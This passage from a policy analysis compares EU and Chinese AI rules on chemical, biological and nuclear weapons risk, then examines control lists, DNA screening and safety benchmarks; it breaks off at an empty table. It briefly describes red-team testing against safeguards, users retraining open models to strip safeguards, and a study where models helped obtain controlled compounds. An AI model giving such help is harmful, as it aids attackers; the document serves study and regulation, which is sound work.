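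The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities are advanced enough. The law presumes that they are if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The definition and the classification rules apply regardless of what information about weapons a model contains.

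Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article applies to systemic risks in general, and recital 110 includes CBRN risks among them.

Specialised biology models mostly fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding but will guide enforcement. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only designs proteins does not fit that description. ESM3, one of the largest, also took only about 10^24 operations to train, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could lower that threshold,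 but the duties would still not apply to a model that is not general-purpose.

### How the Code makes CBRN compulsory

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) at the Commission's invitation, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The first signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and, under *Article 55*, show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

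Signatories search for systemic risks that their own model might pose. Whatever they find, they also add four "specified" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The drafters again cited "international approaches" and recital 110 as grounds for choosing these four. Every signatory therefore has to assess CBRN risk, which the recital gives as an example.

The chapter describes the CBRN risk as "enabling" CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use "related weapons or materials", or significantly increasing the harm they could do. A company first writes scenarios of how this might happen with its model. It then tests the model using state-of-the-art methods, which may include question sets, attempts to get round the safeguards, and studies of how much better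 people perform with the model's help. Testers have to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so if the scenario involves a skilled chemist, testing only a beginner's questions is not enough.

Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators unless the new model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception may matter for nuclear risks, where secrecy limits who can do the testing. A company that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

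That decision depends on "systemic risk tiers", levels of capability that the company defines in advance. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but it can use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in testing, the company may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

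The Code's examples of safeguards include removing data from the training set, filtering questions and answers, and opening a model to vetted users first. It encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The BWC has a similar balance, since Article X protects peaceful biology. However, the Code presents its balance as a matter of technical progress, without mentioning the convention.

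A company that plans to publish its weights must consider that users may retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This is stricter than US export law, which does not cover published models. The security commitment is closer to the American approach. It requires signatories to protect unpublished weights against, among others, a team of about ten professional hackers with up to €1 million to spend. But it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, much as the withdrawn US rule on closed weights did.

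### What the regulator learns, and when

Before a company puts a model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report explains why the company considers the CBRN risk acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The AI Office can allow the company to submit the full version up to 15 business days late. The company must update the report when its reasoning no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

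The report must also include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. An American company's samples might contain unpublished technology for producing a listed toxin, and sending them to Brussels would then be an export under US law. The Code allows redactions only if "national security laws" require them. Laws protecting secret nuclear data clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether an ordinary export licence requirement would. The Code also accepts tests that use harmless substitutes for classified material.

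If a model contributes to someone's death, the company has 10 days to report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It has 15 days if the model contributes to serious harm to health. These deadlines apply only once someone has been harmed. The Cologne ricin maker had not yet hurt anyone when police arrested him. If a chatbot had given him the instructions, the case would probably have counted as a "near miss", which has no reporting deadline, though the company might have had to update its report. The Code also has no rule on when to call the police, even if a company finds a plot in progress.

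### What is left for weapons law to define

The AI Act does not refer to the BWC, the CWC, the NPT, Resolution 1540, the Australia Group or Regulation 2021/821, the EU's export control law for dual-use goods. The nearest thing to a proliferation crime in the Act is trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials, which Annex II lists among the offences that can justify live facial recognition by the police. That list has no connection with the rules on AI models.

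The Code's safety chapter also cites no weapons treaty, control list or export law. It mentions "proliferation capabilities" once, as a possible source of risk. A recital says that other EU laws complement the chapter, which would include Regulation 2021/821, though the chapter doesn't name it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's guidelines cover other matters, such as who counts as a provider and what it means to place a model on the market.

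Several important questions therefore have answers in weapons law but not in the Code:

| Question | Code of Practice | Weapons law |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chemical or an agent a weapon? | No definition | Its purpose, under the general-purpose criterion in the BWC and CWC |
| Which agents should testers ask about? | No list | The CWC's schedules and the EU's export control list are starting points |
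| Whose weapons matter? | Those of "malicious actors", a term it leaves undefined | Everyone's for chemical and biological weapons, while the NPT treats five states differently |
| How much help is too much? | A "significant" increase in risk, measured against the company's own tiers | Any help can be a crime if the helper has the required knowledge or intent |
| Do accidents count? | Yes | Mostly not, since the weapons bans depend on purpose |

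Leaving out a list of agents is as defensible here as in the US guidelines, but leaving out a definition is harder to justify. One company might test whether its model helps turn industrial chemicals such as chlorine into weapons, while another might test only for nerve agents, and both could say they had assessed chemical risks. The AI Office can question the second company's choice, but it would have to rely on general terms like "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" rather than a legal definition.

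The two bodies of law also differ in the scale of harm they cover. Making a small amount of ricin to poison one person can violate a national weapons law. A model that helps with this may not pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. A company could therefore set its CBRN tiers around mass-casualty attacks and ignore smaller ones. The Code's description of CBRN risk sets no minimum number of victims, but the Act's definition of systemic risk makes it plausible to read the Code as covering only mass-casualty attacks.

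### Who makes which law in the EU

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and its rules on weapons are based on several of these powers. The AI Act is mainly internal-market law, based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that companies can sell across borders. Regulation 2021/821 is trade policy under Article 207, where only the EU may legislate.

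The member states are parties to the weapons conventions and write most of the criminal law that implements them. Germany's War Weapons Control Act, for example, makes it a crime to develop, make, trade in, acquire or possess chemical or biological weapons, or to induce or promote such conduct. It also applies to Germans who do these things abroad. In 2020 a Düsseldorf court sentenced a man who had made ricin in Cologne to ten years in prison for producing a biological weapon and preparing a serious act of violence.

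The EU can set minimum rules for some serious cross-border crimes, and it has done so for terrorism. A 2017 directive requires most member states to punish anyone who researches, makes, possesses, supplies or uses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons with a terrorist aim. It also covers teaching someone to make such weapons if the teacher knows the student plans to use the skills for terrorism. The directive doesn't cover a person who builds a weapon out of a private grudge, so only national law applies in that case.

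Suppose a man in Germany makes a toxin with help from a French company's chatbot. German prosecutors would deal with the man, and the company too if it knew of his plans. The AI Office would examine whether the company had tested its model properly. If the company also wanted to send unpublished know-how about the toxin to a customer in Brazil, French export officials would decide whether to grant a licence. Each authority would apply a different law, and the AI Act gives the AI Office no role in enforcing the other two laws.

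The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A European defence ministry that built an AI system to design a nerve agent would therefore breach the CWC but not the AI Act.

This division explains why the link is loose, but the EU could still have made a closer one. EU laws often borrow definitions from one another, even when they rest on different powers. In July 2026, for instance, the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material to the AI Act and took the definition from a criminal law directive. It could similarly have defined CBRN weapons through the 2017 terrorism directive or pointed developers to the export control list.

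### What changed in 2026

That ban was part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplified parts of the AI Act. The Omnibus also postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. Those duties are separate from the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 shows no change to the classification rules.

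The Omnibus also affects how the Commission supervises CBRN risk by removing its power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act. According to the recitals, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. A company can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but signing the code does not establish that the company's CBRN testing was good enough.

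The AI Office's sole authority also expanded to cover most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, even if different subsidiaries made the system and the model. This helps with CBRN risk because a chatbot's filters are often part of the system around the model, and a single regulator can now check the filters and the model together.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

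The Omnibus also shows that the EU is willing to ban an AI system over its misuse. The new prohibition covers systems meant to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, whether or not the company knew what a particular user wanted. A similar rule for chemical and biological weapons would avoid the need to prove knowledge, which limits the criminal law. The EU has not adopted one, and it still treats help with a nerve agent as a risk for companies to manage.

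### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission has proposed a more direct control on the physical side of biology. On 16 December 2025, it adopted proposals for a Biotech Act, consisting of a regulation and a directive, according to a European Commission (2026) staff working document. Most of the package aims to help Europe's biotechnology industry, but the regulation also contains biosecurity rules.

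IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026) describes rules that would require companies selling "biotechnology products of concern" to check who their customers are and why they need the products. Export officials ask much the same about foreign buyers, but the proposed rules would also cover sales within Europe. They would go further than the 2024 US framework for DNA orders, whose requirements were tied to federal research funding.

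The law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the screening and reporting duties also cover benchtop synthesis equipment, which lets a laboratory make its own DNA. Otherwise, someone whose order failed the checks could buy a machine instead. An Advisory Group on Biosecurity would monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The group could draw official attention to the specialised models that the AI Act mostly does not cover, but monitoring is weaker than the testing and reporting that Article 55 requires of general-purpose models.

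The biosecurity rules also depend on agreement about unrelated matters. In June 2026, national governments settled their position on the directive, which covers subjects such as genetically modified micro-organisms, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) described a dispute over how long drug companies should keep exclusive rights to their products. That dispute concerns the regulation, which then still needed approval from both the governments and the European Parliament.

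## What do Chinese AI documents take from weapons law?

China's most detailed official account of AI risks is a voluntary framework from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee. The first version, from 2024, borrows a heading from Chinese export control law and tells companies to follow export rules when they provide models abroad. Neither the US guidelines nor the EU Code of Practice does this. But the rules that companies must meet before offering a chatbot to the public in China focus on political and other harmful content, and do not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a chatbot helped someone make a toxin, prosecutors would have to rely on older laws about dangerous substances, terrorism and internet services.

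### Version 1.0: AI as a dual-use technology

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists weapons under the heading "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". The committee warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons.

The Chinese heading, *liangyong wuxiang he jishu*, is a technical term that the commerce ministry had used in its 2005 rules on import and export licences. The sentence below it describes AI itself as a dual-use item or technology, but the official English translation omits this description. The description has no direct legal effect, because China's 2024 control list has no entry for AI models.

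The rest of the entry seems to come from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order's definition of a dual-use model uses the same four verbs (design, synthesise, acquire and use), followed by a similar clause about automated hacking of many targets. NIST took its definition from the same order, so the Chinese and American documents share a source, which is not a weapons treaty. TC260 dropped radiological weapons from the American list and added missiles. This matches Chinese export control law, which groups nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with the means of delivering them.

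TC260 recommends several measures that involve weapons or export control:

- Developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data.
- Companies that provide models or algorithms abroad should comply with export controls.
- Companies should become better at tracing the "end use" of their systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.

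End use is another export control term. A foreign buyer of a listed fermenter may have to certify what the equipment will be used for, and officials can check whether it is still in the factory the buyer named. The end use of a chatbot's answer is harder to trace because the user can copy the answer and close the account. TC260 does not explain how a company would trace it.

The connection with export control is also looser than it looks. In a table that matches risks with measures, TC260 pairs weapons misuse with end-use tracing and limits on what a service can do, but oddly pairs export control compliance with harmful or poisoned training data. TC260 expects Chinese developers to obey China's export controls, but elsewhere it lists other countries' export restrictions among the risks to China's AI supply chain and calls them "unilateral coercive measures".

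### Version 2.0: losing control of knowledge

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The weapons entry now has its own heading, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, translate as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". They consider the entry perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

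*Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), quotes the reasoning. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while answering, called retrieval-augmented generation. Extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn how to make and use the weapons, "undermining existing control regimes" and increasing the danger to peace in every region.

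The passage does not name any of these regimes. Diplomats often use "export control regimes" for supplier groups such as the Australia Group, but TC260 is unlikely to mean only those, because China belongs to neither the Australia Group nor the Missile Technology Control Regime, the equivalent group for missiles. TC260 may also mean the BWC, the CWC and the NPT, although these treaties mainly bind governments and TC260 is worried about terrorists.

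Resolution 1540 fits best, because its main duties concern non-state actors and it also covers missiles and other means of delivery. TC260 may also mean China's own controls on laboratories, chemicals and exports, which implement the resolution domestically. In either case, the warning is most convincing for know-how, because requiring a licence for an unpublished production method achieves little if a chatbot can work out the method for anyone who asks. Controls on precursors and pathogens would still hinder terrorists.

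### Removing weapons data from training

Sheehan and Singer quote one of version 2.0's remedies, which is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. TC260 had recommended this in almost the same words a year earlier, although it described the risk differently then.

Developers may find the advice hard to follow because it does not define sensitive data. Removing a protocol for producing a listed toxin is fairly simple, but removing the microbiology a terrorist would need to understand it would also make the model less useful to medical students. TC260 could have referred developers to the pathogens, toxins and technologies on China's export control list as a starting point.

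There is some evidence that the remedy works. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models on text after filtering out material about dangerous biology. The models did not become noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt. A model that can search for documents might get the information the same way, so filtering does not address the risk from retrieval systems, which TC260 itself warns about.

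Filtering training data is more promising for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish. A user who downloads a model can switch off a separate filter on its answers, but cannot easily add knowledge that the model never learned. In version 2.0, TC260 recognises that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its specific countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, is to strengthen assessments of how flaws spread from one model to another.

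### How much weight the framework has

The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores its advice on weapons data breaks no law. Weapons are one of nearly thirty risks it lists, and Sheehan and Singer note that China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control political content. They still take the framework seriously because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, guided the work, and China tends to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States does. They quote Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who thinks version 2.0 brought existential risks, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, into policy considerations.

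One standard already in preparation covers how to grade AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, describes five levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. These criteria could underrate a specialised biology model with a few hundred users, even if it were better than a popular chatbot at designing toxins.

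TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, the new version updates the list of risks and the measures against them but keeps the same basic approach. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, describes a greater emphasis on matching safeguards to the level of risk. Neither source mentions weapons. In the CNR report, the CAC official Wang Zhiwei says China still needs regular professional testing of AI guardrails. This gap is relevant to weapons because guardrails are often what stops a model from answering a dangerous question.

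### The rules for public chatbots

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or extremism, or violates other laws. Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under one of these prohibitions, but the measures do not mention weapons.

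Article 14 of the Interim Measures may be more useful against someone planning a poisoning. If a company discovers a user engaging in illegal activities through its service, it must act against them, for example by suspending the account. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. The EU's Code of Practice has no equivalent rule on when to report a user to the police.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adds detail to these rules. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the process for registering services with regulators, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from China's market regulator, SAMR, has an annex listing 31 risks in training data and AI-generated content. None is about weapons. The closest are endangering national security, promoting terrorism or extremism, and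 "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations".

The standard's tests follow the same list of 31 risks. A company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all of them, with at least 50 for each kind of political or discriminatory content and 20 for each of the others. It passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers are free of the listed risks. A company could include questions about nerve agents under terrorism or illegal content, but it could also pass without asking any. A 90% pass rate makes more sense for insults than for weapons, because one accurate set of instructions could be enough for an attacker.

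The standard also requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. This spares ordinary users needless refusals, but it also helps a careful attacker. For example, Blum's imagined question about spraying farmland with little pesticide is not obviously extreme, so the model would have to answer it whatever the user planned.

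TC260 was more explicit in its earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on which the national standard builds. That document advised companies to pay attention to the possible use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The reminder was general, with no test attached, and the main requirements of the 2025 standard do not repeat it.

| Document | Legal force | Are weapons mentioned? |
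|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | No. The nearest headings are national security, terrorism and other illegal content |
| Basic Safety Requirements, February 2024 | Technical guidance | Yes, in a general reminder about long-term risks |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Voluntary | Yes, as misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
| GB/T 45654, April 2025 | Recommended, but supports registration | Not among the 31 risks |
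| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary | Yes, as loss of control over knowledge and capabilities |

China's binding rules could still come to cover weapons. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government's planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law, and the standards authority approved plans for a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents. For now, the most direct promises on advanced AI risks come from companies. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025) reports that their voluntary commitments have covered these risks since July 2025.

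### The Biosecurity Law and the chemical rules

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is much closer to the treaties. Article 85 defines a biological weapon in nearly the same words as Article I of the BWC, including the general-purpose criterion. Article 61 prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring, keeping or using such weapons. It also prohibits inciting, funding or helping others to develop or acquire them "in any way". This ban on assistance is wider than the BWC's, which leaves out help to individuals.

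Article 61 could therefore apply to an AI company that knowingly helps a lone extremist. It does not specify what the helper must know, but a court would probably be reluctant to apply it to a company that did not know what the user intended. Article 62 requires government departments to draw up lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons. Officials could in principle use it to list a specialised biology model as a technology, without waiting for an AI law.

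Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law also bars individuals from buying or possessing important equipment or special biological agents on the official control list, and it requires organisations that buy them to register the purchase. A chatbot's advice is less useful to someone who cannot legally obtain the equipment or agents needed to follow it.

The chemical rules depend more on lists. The 1995 Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals divide chemicals into four categories. The first three correspond broadly to the CWC's schedules, and the fourth covers other organic chemicals that the convention requires governments to declare. Companies need approval to make the most dangerous ones, and may make them only for research, medicine or protection. The regulations also restrict the import and export of technology for producing chemicals in the first three categories. Within China,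 they mainly control the chemicals themselves, so a domestic chatbot does not need a permit to explain how to make one.

Chinese legal scholars have begun to connect this older law with AI. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, includes a chapter by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. Li lists the Biosecurity Law among the laws that govern such misuse, along with other laws and regulations that mostly concern data, networks and online content. The list, which is not exhaustive, omits the Export Control Law and the chemical regulations.

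### Criminal liability for users and developers

China's Criminal Law has no separate offence of making a chemical or biological weapon. Prosecutors rely on broader offences:

| Article | What it punishes | Who might commit the offence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 114 and 115 | Releasing toxic, radioactive or infectious substances in a way that endangers the public | A user who carries out an attack |
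| 120-2 | Preparing for terrorism, for example by obtaining dangerous materials or planning an attack | A user who plans an attack with a chatbot |
| 125 | Illegally making, trading, transporting or storing such substances in a way that endangers the public | A user who follows a chatbot's instructions, or someone who knowingly helps |
| 286-1 | Failing to carry out legal duties to manage online safety after regulators order a correction, with serious results | A company that ignores an order to fix its service |
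| 287-2 | Knowingly giving technical support to people who commit crimes through information networks | A developer or cloud company that keeps serving a known criminal |
| 295 | Teaching others how to commit crimes | Someone who deliberately builds a model to teach poisoning |

Suppose a man in China asks a Chinese chatbot how to extract ricin and then makes some. He could face charges under Article 125 if prosecutors can show that he endangered the public. They would not have to prove that he had chosen a victim or that the ricin met the treaty definition of a weapon. If he belonged to a terrorist group, Article 120-2 could apply before he made anything.

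The company would probably not be guilty under Article 125 unless it knew what he was doing and helped anyway. Article 287-2 also requires knowledge, but courts can infer it from certain facts, such as that a company carried on after regulators warned it. Article 287-2 may not fit this case, however, because the man used the internet to learn about ricin but made it in his kitchen, and a court might decide that he did not commit the crime through a network.

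Under Article 286-1, the company could be liable for the serious consequences if it refused a regulator's order to correct a failure to meet its legal duties, even if it did not know about the man. A weakness of laws that depend on knowledge is that they give companies an incentive to avoid monitoring users, and Article 286-1 reduces that incentive. But the article applies only after regulators have noticed the problem and issued an order, and regulators who rely on the 31 listed risks may not be looking for ricin recipes.

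### China's arms control diplomacy

The government's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, draws this connection less strongly than TC260 does. It groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new fields that need international security rules, and covers nonproliferation in a separate chapter. Its discussion of AI focuses on armed forces, which it says should use AI cautiously and keep it under human control. China's 2021 position paper on AI, which it submitted to UN talks on conventional weapons, also concerned military uses.

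In a passage that Li quotes, the Chinese government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. It also says that AI developers should follow applicable international law. The passage does not mention any weapons treaty or Resolution 1540, although the resolution covers the same kinds of terrorists and criminals. At the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun criticised developed countries for obstructing others' access to technology. China makes the same complaint about the Australia Group.

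Chinese scholars disagree about how much AI policy should borrow from nonproliferation. In Lu and colleagues, Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, argues that the NPT system has kept nuclear weapons from terrorists indirectly, by having governments guard the materials, take responsibility for their own companies and laboratories, and agree that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that AI policy can copy this, because models, data and computing power are already spread across civilian industry and nobody can count them or lock them up like plutonium. He proposes an AI version of nonproliferation that targets the most dangerous uses rather than the technology.

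Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to bring highly capable models and key equipment into multilateral export controls. Sun acknowledges that existing controls mostly serve technological competition, but thinks they can still keep powerful models away from unidentified users. He cites the US rule on closed model weights as an example and suggests that cloud companies check who is training large models. His position is surprising for a Chinese scholar because the Chinese government objects to American chip controls. It is also hard to reconcile with open-weight publishing, since regulators cannot use a licence to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

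Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only when combined with other weaknesses, such as poor laboratory supervision, easy access to materials across borders and practical skills shared online. If Qi is right, governments can reduce the danger by enforcing the older controls on laboratories and materials, even where they cannot control the models. Qi also suggests that China and the United States adopt similar basic safeguards on AI models' answers to chemical and biological questions. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also support international cooperation. They signed an April 2026 statement urging countries to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

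### Compared with the US and EU texts

The Chinese framework is closest to weapons law in its approach to exports. Version 1.0 applies export controls to the model itself. NIST's draft mentions export controls only as a possible limit on sharing test results, and the EU's Code does not mention them. Version 2.0 also presents AI misuse as a threat to existing weapons controls. NIST treats such controls mainly as obstacles that already slow attackers, and the EU's Code does not discuss them.

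China's requirements for companies are further from weapons law than the EU's. Every company that signs the EU's Code must assess CBRN risk, while a Chinese company can register a chatbot without testing it for weapons risks. NIST's draft and TC260's framework are both voluntary, but NIST's draft gives developers far more detailed guidance.

TC260's advice to remove weapons knowledge from training data also differs from most weapons law. Export licensing can allow a vaccine laboratory to obtain a sensitive method while denying it to a suspicious buyer, but a model without that knowledge can't provide it to either. Unlike Article X of the BWC and the EU's Code, the advice makes no allowance for peaceful biology, even though China is among the strongest defenders of Article X at the convention's meetings.

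## Do lists of controlled agents still work when AI can design new ones?

The US, EU and Chinese AI documents leave developers to decide which agents to test for or filter out. Some developers and researchers use the official control lists for this, because a computer can check a name much more easily than a purpose. The lists work well for agents that governments already know about but help much less with a toxin or virus that an AI model has just designed, and governments can take years to add an entry. Rules based on what an agent does, or on what a user wants to do with it, can cover some agents missing from the lists, but they are harder to write and apply.

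### How developers and DNA suppliers use the lists

Some companies use control lists to help decide which questions a chatbot should refuse. Anthropic's instructions for its filters, published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), define harmful topics partly by reference to Schedule 1 of the CWC. The schedules are a convenient starting point, but a filter that relied on them alone would miss chlorine, which they don't list.

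*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives lists a smaller role. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions in this test, which measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions while still answering ordinary ones. A label marks the questions about officially listed agents so that developers can apply stricter rules to them, but the test mainly divides its questions by topic. It has 249 questions on knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 on risky research that approved scientists may need to discuss, and 144 that a model should always answer. Some questions name no agent, so a model cannot pass just by recognising names.

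Filters on training data can also start from a list, though not necessarily a legal one. To remove dangerous biology from training data for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compiled their own blocklist of terms. A small AI classifier then checked the documents that the blocklist had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, partly because a simple word search had already ruled out most of the documents.

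Export controls have influenced which test questions researchers publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues released 4,157 multiple-choice questions as an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. They dropped every question an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped them assess the collection against US export rules for military and dual-use items. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions private. The two models they tested scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, so withholding them seems to have done little harm to the test.

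DNA suppliers have used lists for longer. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American research consortium, describes US guidance from 2010 that recommended comparing orders with large sequence databases and looking for those whose closest match was unique to an agent on the federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The guidance was voluntary, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* notes that it also reminded suppliers of their binding duties under the pathogen and export rules. The screening software has been harder to test. When Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) held a workshop on the problem, they had four official lists to consider, from the Australia Group, the EU and two US agencies, but no shared test materials.

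A model can also identify a substance as controlled and help with it anyway. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to identify 100 hazardous or controlled compounds and, separately, to help make or obtain them. The models gave substantial help in 73% of cases where they had mentioned the compound's legal status and 78% of cases where they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the compounds in the team's wider collection are medicines and recreational drugs, so models may help less with nerve agents. Still, the result is a good reason to put a separate filter around a model instead of relying on what it has learned about the law.

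### Agents that nobody has named

A list can only name agents that somebody has already thought of. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a commercial drug-discovery model could generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. In discussing the study, the OPCW's scientific advisers say they believe that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". These are mostly predictions, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable, impossible to make or less toxic than expected.

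King and colleagues used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, taking a natural virus as their template. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to the review *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management*. Doctors hope to use similar viruses against infections. Because these viruses attack bacteria and not people, the experiment does not show that AI can design a working human virus. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models involved, had deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses as a result.

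Able, Alexanian and colleagues warn in *Beyond Sequence Similarity* that AI-designed genes and proteins may also escape the checks that screen DNA orders for similarity to known agents.

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for years, because new, unlisted recreational drugs keep appearing. Shao and colleagues tested whether software could have recognised such drugs before governments controlled them, using only the lists available at the time. This is a fairer test than checking whether software can recognise compounds similar to those it has already seen. The software looked for compounds that resembled listed ones, and it missed some whose core structures were new to the lists. This result suggests that extending a list to close relatives of listed compounds helps with small changes to a molecule but not with a truly new design.

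However, designing an agent is only one step towards a weapon. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology, some of them with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, though they showed signs of helping with individual steps. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trial offers limited reassurance. But an attacker with modest skills has good reason to choose an agent that is known to work, and most of those are on the lists. New designs are a greater concern with governments and skilled groups, which can make and test them.

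Lists of equipment also remain useful when the agent is new. A listed fermenter needs an export licence whether the buyer plans to grow anthrax or a microbe that nobody has described. These controls matter because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most biological AI tools are open-weight, so their developers cannot monitor what users design with them.

### How long a new entry takes

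The addition of the Novichok nerve agents to the CWC's schedules shows how slowly the lists change. So does the US rule of December 2024, which put several earlier Australia Group decisions into force, including controls on machines that assemble peptides (short proteins) and on a chemical the group had previously overlooked.

| Item | Starting point | Decision | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
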